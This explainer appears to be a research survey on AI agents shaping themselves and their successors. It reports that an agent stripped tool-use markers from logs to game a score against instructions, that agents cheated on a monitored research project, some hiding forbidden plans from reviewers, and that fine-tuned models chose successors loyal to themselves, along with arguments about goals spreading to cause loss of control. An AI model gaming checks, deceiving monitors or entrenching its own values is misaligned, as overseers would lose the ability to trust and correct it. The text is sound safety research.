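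An outer loop could also undo MONA's effect on behaviour. Suppose a company trains twenty models with MONA and releases the one whose programs most often pass the tests it writes. The company will tend to pick a model that happens to write easy tests, thereby selecting for the strategy that MONA had stopped rewarding. It could avoid this by choosing with better tests that it had kept out of training. But Lindner says the programming experiment represents a developer who cannot reliably check solutions, and such a developer would have no better tests to keep back.

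## Where AI agents do shape themselves and their successors

By late 2026, AI agents make many of the decisions about what goes into a model's prompt, tools and training. They leave notes for later sessions, brief other models, edit the software that runs them and write training data, in one case for a model more capable than themselves. A designer who says that models never choose their own dispositions assumes that people make these decisions.

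For the old argument about self-modification to hold, the agent must also be able to change how some later system decides, something must respond to that change, and the benefit must arrive before the episode ends.

| Channel | What the agent controls | When the effect comes | What responds to the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes and memory files | Text that later sessions read | After the session, though perhaps within the same task | Later sessions, and anyone who reads the files |
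| Instructions to sub-agents | What the sub-agents are told to do | Usually within the task | The sub-agents |
| Scaffolding code | Tools and workflow around a fixed model | In later versions, or at once if the agent edits itself while working | Benchmark tests |
| Training data | Examples that change a model's weights | After an update, which may come before scoring | Tests of the updated model |
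| Reward functions | What another system learns to pursue | After that system trains | The system in training |
| Research on later models | Training methods, code and data | Test scores during the project, other effects later | Code reviewers and automated audits |

Most of these agents are not being trained while they work, so no reward defines their episodes. The nearest equivalent is the task they were given, because in training the actions within one task would usually share a reward.

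### Notes, prompts and sub-agents

OpenClaw is open-source software for running AI agents on a user's own machines. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that text files in an agent's workspace supply its identity and memory. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality and values, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. An agent with permission to edit that file could change its behavior in all later sessions without altering the model's weights.

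Operators can supervise their agents very lightly. The AI Incident Database covers a 2026 case in which an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a plotting library, and published a blog post about the dispute that followed. Its operator had not read the post beforehand, and described sending the agent replies of five to ten words. After the negative feedback, the operator told it only to act more professionally. The operator later released the "soul" document that defined the agent's personality. An agent supervised this lightly could rewrite such a document long before anyone checked it.

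In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave models this kind of rewriting as their only task. Across 54 runs, six models from 2024 and 2025 each started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. A model could draft a new prompt and test it in conversations with a copy of itself. It then either adopted the draft and left a handover message for the next version, or declared that no further change would help. Some runs had no assigned goal, while in others the goal was a happier or a better version of the model.

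The two Claude models stopped on their own in all 18 of their runs, usually within three versions. GPT-4o stopped in one run out of nine. Stroganov let another GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still had not stopped. Around version 50, it was replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" while keeping the prompt's structure the same, and describing the result as a significant improvement.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models' prompts and persisted through the rewriting, even in the longest run. This is some evidence that repeated self-editing does not quickly change a model's values. But Stroganov measured only the content of the prompts and did not measure how models behaved under them. The models also had no strategic reason to change, because no outside party rewarded them for having one disposition over another.

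The old argument applies more closely to sub-agents. An agent that divides up its work writes each sub-agent's starting instructions, and if one reward covers all the work, those instructions affect that reward within the agent's own episode. Like Soares and Fallenstein's agent before it is copied, it can decide how several copies will behave before any of them exists. Suppose two copies will play the copy dilemma and the parent's reward is the sum of their points. The parent gets 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one defects, and 2 if both defect. A causal reasoner therefore tells both to cooperate. It can do this without having to change its own decision rule, and the instructions lapse when the sub-agents finish unless it saves them in a file for reuse.

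### Agents that edit their own code

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with testing. Its programming agent can edit its own scaffolding (the prompts, tools and workflow around the model), but the model's weights stay fixed.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one. At each step it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent's test logs lead to a proposal for a new feature, and the parent writes that feature into its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of problems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several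 programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

The first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, but a descendant could replace a single passage. Other descendants made several attempts at a problem and had a second model choose the best. When the experimenters switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench problems with the original scaffolding and 59.5 percent with the evolved scaffolding.

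A parent makes the edit because that is its task, and it gains nothing from its offspring's score. But the archive can reward changes whose benefits appear much later. Twice on the way to the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored lower than its parent, but the system kept it and built on it. Selection therefore works over a longer period than any one agent's task, as in the outer loops that led Krueger and colleagues' learners to cooperate.

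Newer systems differ in when the benefit of a change arrives. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of a whole clade (an agent and its descendants). An agent can therefore score well because of what its descendants achieve. Live-SWE-Agent, by contrast, extends its own tools while working on a problem. An episode-limited agent would have its own reason to make that kind of change, because the better tool helps with the current task.

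In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let the agent edit the improvement procedure, which had been fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The part of the program that makes changes has access to earlier agents, their results and the number of rounds remaining. Its designers explicitly gave it the long-term task of improving later performance, possibly many generations on. Some of these agents gave themselves persistent memory and a record of their performance. When the experimenters applied the evolved improvement procedure to a new subject, grading Olympiad mathematics, it still produced better agents. The underlying model stayed fixed throughout, and in the main experiments the agents could not change how the system tested them or chose parents.

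### Models that write their own training data

An agent can also change a model's weights by choosing what the model learns from. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as an executable procedure by which a system intends to modify itself to do better at a task. A self-edit could in principle be any code, but existing systems restrict it to training examples and settings.

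*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method for training models to write self-edits. In the first experiment, the model reads a passage, writes out some of its implications and trains on them. The updated model then answers questions without seeing the passage, and its score is the reward for the edit. SEAL raised the share of correct answers from 33.5 to 47.0 percent. In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, the model chose how to vary the examples and how fast to learn from them. After training, 72.5 percent of its edits led to a correct answer, up from 20 percent, but the test used only eight puzzles, which the experimenters had picked because they were solvable.

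In SEAL the benefit of self-modification arrives within the episode, and the optimiser reinforces the model's choices about how to change itself. But it follows only part of the effect. The reward r depends on the model's weights θ in two ways, because θ determines both which edit the model writes and what kind of model the edit has to work on. The slope of the expected reward is therefore

E[r·∇ log p(edit)] + E[∇r]

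where ∇ stands for the rate of change as θ changes, and p(edit) is the probability of writing that edit. Zweiger and colleagues treat r as fixed with respect to θ, which drops the second term. Policy-gradient training makes a similar omission in Parfit's hitchhiker, where it ignores how the driver responds to the model's chance of paying. SEAL thus rewards a model for writing good edits but not directly for being easy to improve.

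A model that can only write out the implications of a passage, or choose settings for rotating a puzzle grid, has little opportunity to install a new decision rule through its training data. It would have much more if it could write any training text.

### Agents that train other models

Some agents decide what another system will pursue. In one of the tasks in *Hyperagents*, the agent designs reward functions for robots, but the experimenters still decide how to score the agent.

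An agent that can edit its own code may still interfere with the evidence behind its score. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix a fault in which the model made up results from tools it had not used. They added markers to the logs wherever the agent had used a tool, so that they could detect faked results. One agent reached a score of 1.67 without tampering. Another reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and the fault remained. In terms of the inspector example, this agent changed what the inspector would see but kept the behaviour she was looking for.

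The most extensive case so far of agents working on other models comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 reduced ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, wrote the code and trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program then scored the result. Each new attempt began in a fresh session, where the agent learned about earlier attempts from a memory file. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven faults where a comparison was made, the agents beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who could not revise their proposals after seeing results.

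These agents chose the training objective and the data, but could not train the target model on their own outputs or on those of any other frontier model. The ban was meant to ensure that any gain came from the method. It also blocked the most direct way for an agent to pass on its own dispositions. About three quarters of the methods used text that the target model had generated.

The project also included monitors that rewarded agents for committing to a method. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, and the system froze the description. One monitor checked the agent's code against the rules, and another checked it against the description. If the agent later changed the code, it needed new approval before it could get a score. A causal reasoner has an ordinary reason to accept such a commitment, because it needs approval to get a score and approval depends on what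 the monitors read.

It also has a reason to cheat if it expects to get away with it. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to hide from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden. None of the 39 produced a method that they reported as the best for a fault.

In a further experiment, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. The audit might not reveal whether the successor had acquired a preference or way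 of reasoning outside those ten faults.

### A better score is not a new decision theory

No agent in these experiments compared causal decision theory with a rival and installed the one it preferred. The agents raised their scores by becoming better at programming, and causal reasoning wasn't what had been losing them points. For example, a tool that edits one passage instead of a whole file helps a causal reasoner and an FDT agent equally.

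The tests also responded to what the agents did, not to how they decided. Everitt and colleagues proved that, under the same condition, an agent with an optimal policy has no reason to install a worse one. If the condition fails, the old argument applies again. Suppose other agents could read an agent's SOUL.md before deciding whether to trade with it, and could check that it followed the file. The agent would then have a causal reason to write a binding promise there, if the trade benefited it within its current task.

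The designer's premise is no longer true as stated, because models do face choices about what later systems will be like. It still holds in a narrower form, since researchers have not reported a model using such a choice to replace its decision rule. They have more evidence about what models would do with a successor's goals.

### What models choose for a successor

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked five open models to choose how to train a successor. In the scenario, the model has built a more capable successor that has no goals yet, and the model will retire once the successor is in use. It can train the successor as its own continuation, train it to obey the retiring model before the operator, or train it to follow the operator. The models chose to have the successor follow the operator in 96 percent of responses.

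Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the version, "I" referred to the model's weights, the running process, the model family, the model's goal or the model's preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or intentions. Even so, the versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor their own continuation in 43 to 48 percent of responses, compared with about 10 percent for those that identified with their weights or the running process.

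A model that identifies with the running process is the closest of these to an episode-limited agent, because by its own account it ends when the process does. It left the successor to the operator 86 percent of the time. But Hao and Ho also let the models adjust the successor's training data, which contained equal shares of examples for six self-conceptions. The model that identified with the process increased the share for its own self-conception in 69 percent of responses. It did not expect to survive in the successor, and the change did not affect the successor's task. An agent with no stake in its successor could behave this way if it broke ties using its other preferences, though identifying with a process is not the same as caring only about its reward.

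The original models were also less deferential in another scenario, where no backup of the model would survive and nobody could alter the successor after installation. They chose a successor with their own preferences in 98 percent of responses. None of the four options let them leave the matter to the operator, which may explain much of the difference. All these results come from multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and no model built anything.

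*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a similar test question. The model can make its successor share the goals its developers specified, or make it loyal to the model's own values while the successor seems to evaluators to follow the specification. A model might reject the second option because it dislikes deceiving people, so its answer would be weak evidence of whether it wanted its values to continue.

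Redwood Research proposes a more direct method, which it calls an honest test. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training inside an isolated system, and see whether it set its own reward to the maximum. A model that wanted only reward in the current episode should accept, even if it knew developers would then not release it. But it might not believe the offer, since developers could interrupt it and train it not to behave that way.

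### Why a short-term goal may not last

An agent's goal may change even if its decision rule does not. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues that goals such as high reward in the current episode are unlikely to be stable when models reflect on them during long deployments.

One of his reasons is that models have less incentive to spread short-term goals than long-term ones. A model that aims for a result years from now will achieve more of it if other instances work towards it too, so it has a reason to write the goal into shared notes or code. A model that aims for high reward now has no such reason. The long-term goal could then become common even if models started almost every session without it, and no model would need to decide that its old goal was mistaken.

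How far a goal spreads depends on how many readers it reaches. Suppose a session takes up a long-term goal by chance and passes it on to an average of k later sessions, each of which does the same. If k is below 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − k) sessions with that goal, including the first. For example, if only the next session reads a private memory file and it adopts the goal with probability 0.9, k is 0.9 and the expected total is ten sessions. If four agents read a shared forum and each adopts the goal with probability 0.3, k is 1.2, and the goal can keep spreading until it runs out of new readers. If a goal gives nobody a reason to pass it on, k should be close to zero.

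Mallen's other reason is that "reward" may lose its meaning outside training. A model might see that its own work had transformed its surroundings, know that its developers no longer trained it, and conclude that it could get no reward. It could then fall back on its other motives or start reflecting on what to want. Mallen thinks the result of that reflection would be hard to predict.

Some reward-seeking models might avoid this problem by always acting on the possibility that they are still in training, however unlikely it seems. Training somewhat favors this habit, because a model that wrongly thought it had left training might put in less effort and lose reward. Mallen notes that this pressure may be weak. If a model in real use is more confident that it has been deployed than it ever was during training, training does little to shape how it acts at that level of confidence.

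In a later post, Redwood Research describes how the first long-term goal might arise. It could appear by chance, and might have to do so only once. An agent with a very ambitious task might take it as licence to have large effects on the world. An agent that had hidden a mistake might need to hide the cover-up too, and so acquire a growing stake in what happened later. The goal could then spread through memory files, chat channels, shared code, further training during use, or copies of the model running without permission. Redwood's example of a similar spread is the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, though what spread then was a character trait rather than a long-term plan.

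### A new goal or a new rule

Mallen's argument is about what an agent wants, while the old argument is about how it chooses. An agent can start to care about next year and still reason causally, or start to keep acausal bargains and still care only about the current episode. Either agent might stop pressing the button in the button game, so stopping does not by itself show which change has taken place.

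Developers could tell the changes apart by telling the agent its place in the series. In the first episode, the agent has no predecessor to bargain with, so a sensible agent refrains from pressing only if it cares about later episodes. In the last episode, it has no successor to protect, so it refrains only if it treats its predecessor's choice as tied to its own.

| | Knows it is in the first episode | Knows it is in the last episode |
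| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-term goal, causal reasoning | Presses | Presses |
| Long-term goal, causal reasoning | Refrains | Presses |
| Short-term goal, treats similar agents' choices as tied | Presses | Refrains |

The bottom row assumes that the agent still regards its predecessor as similar to itself, even though only the agent knows it is in the last episode.

If an episode-limited causal reasoner acquires a long-term goal, it again has all the usual reasons to replace its decision rule with Son-of-CDT. Designers who worry about this therefore need the short-term goal to last, and Mallen gives reasons to doubt that it will.

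### Reasons to expect more stability

An agent working on a narrow task has little reason to consider its ultimate goals. If it has half an hour of computing time to make a small model less sycophantic, it can finish without considering whether reward exists outside training. Redwood Research links much of the recent misbehaviour to very difficult tasks of large scope. Developers are already giving agents longer and more loosely defined work, such as the 60-hour project with Opus 4.8.

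Many agents also share little memory, which keeps k low. But shared memory is useful, which creates pressure to add more of it. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where their five agents read each other's results, the agents achieved 17.1 percent of the possible improvement on sycophancy, down from 23.3 percent, though each figure comes from a single run. In *Hyperagents*, agents added persistent memory to themselves.

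A model's trained character may keep its goals stable. Stroganov's models kept returning to honesty and curiosity through long series of rewrites, and most of the untuned models' answers to Hao and Ho's first successor question left control with the operator. But fine-tuning on 1,200 dialogues that expressed no preference changed that answer in nearly half of cases for some versions. A character that so little text can change is a weak safeguard if agents help write the training data. Redwood Research recommends several layers of protection, including firm rules against acquiring power-seeking values and a stable attitude in the model toward its own wish for reward.

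There is no known case of a long-term goal arising in one AI agent and spreading to others in the way Mallen describes. He calls this the most plausible way for a company's internal use of AI to lead directly to catastrophic loss of control, but adds that all such routes are currently implausible. To test whether it could happen, he suggests changing the usual safety exercise, in which a team of testers controls everything the untrusted model does. The testers would instead control a small random share of the model's actions and see whether they could use memory and other shared channels to cause a failure somewhere they did not control.
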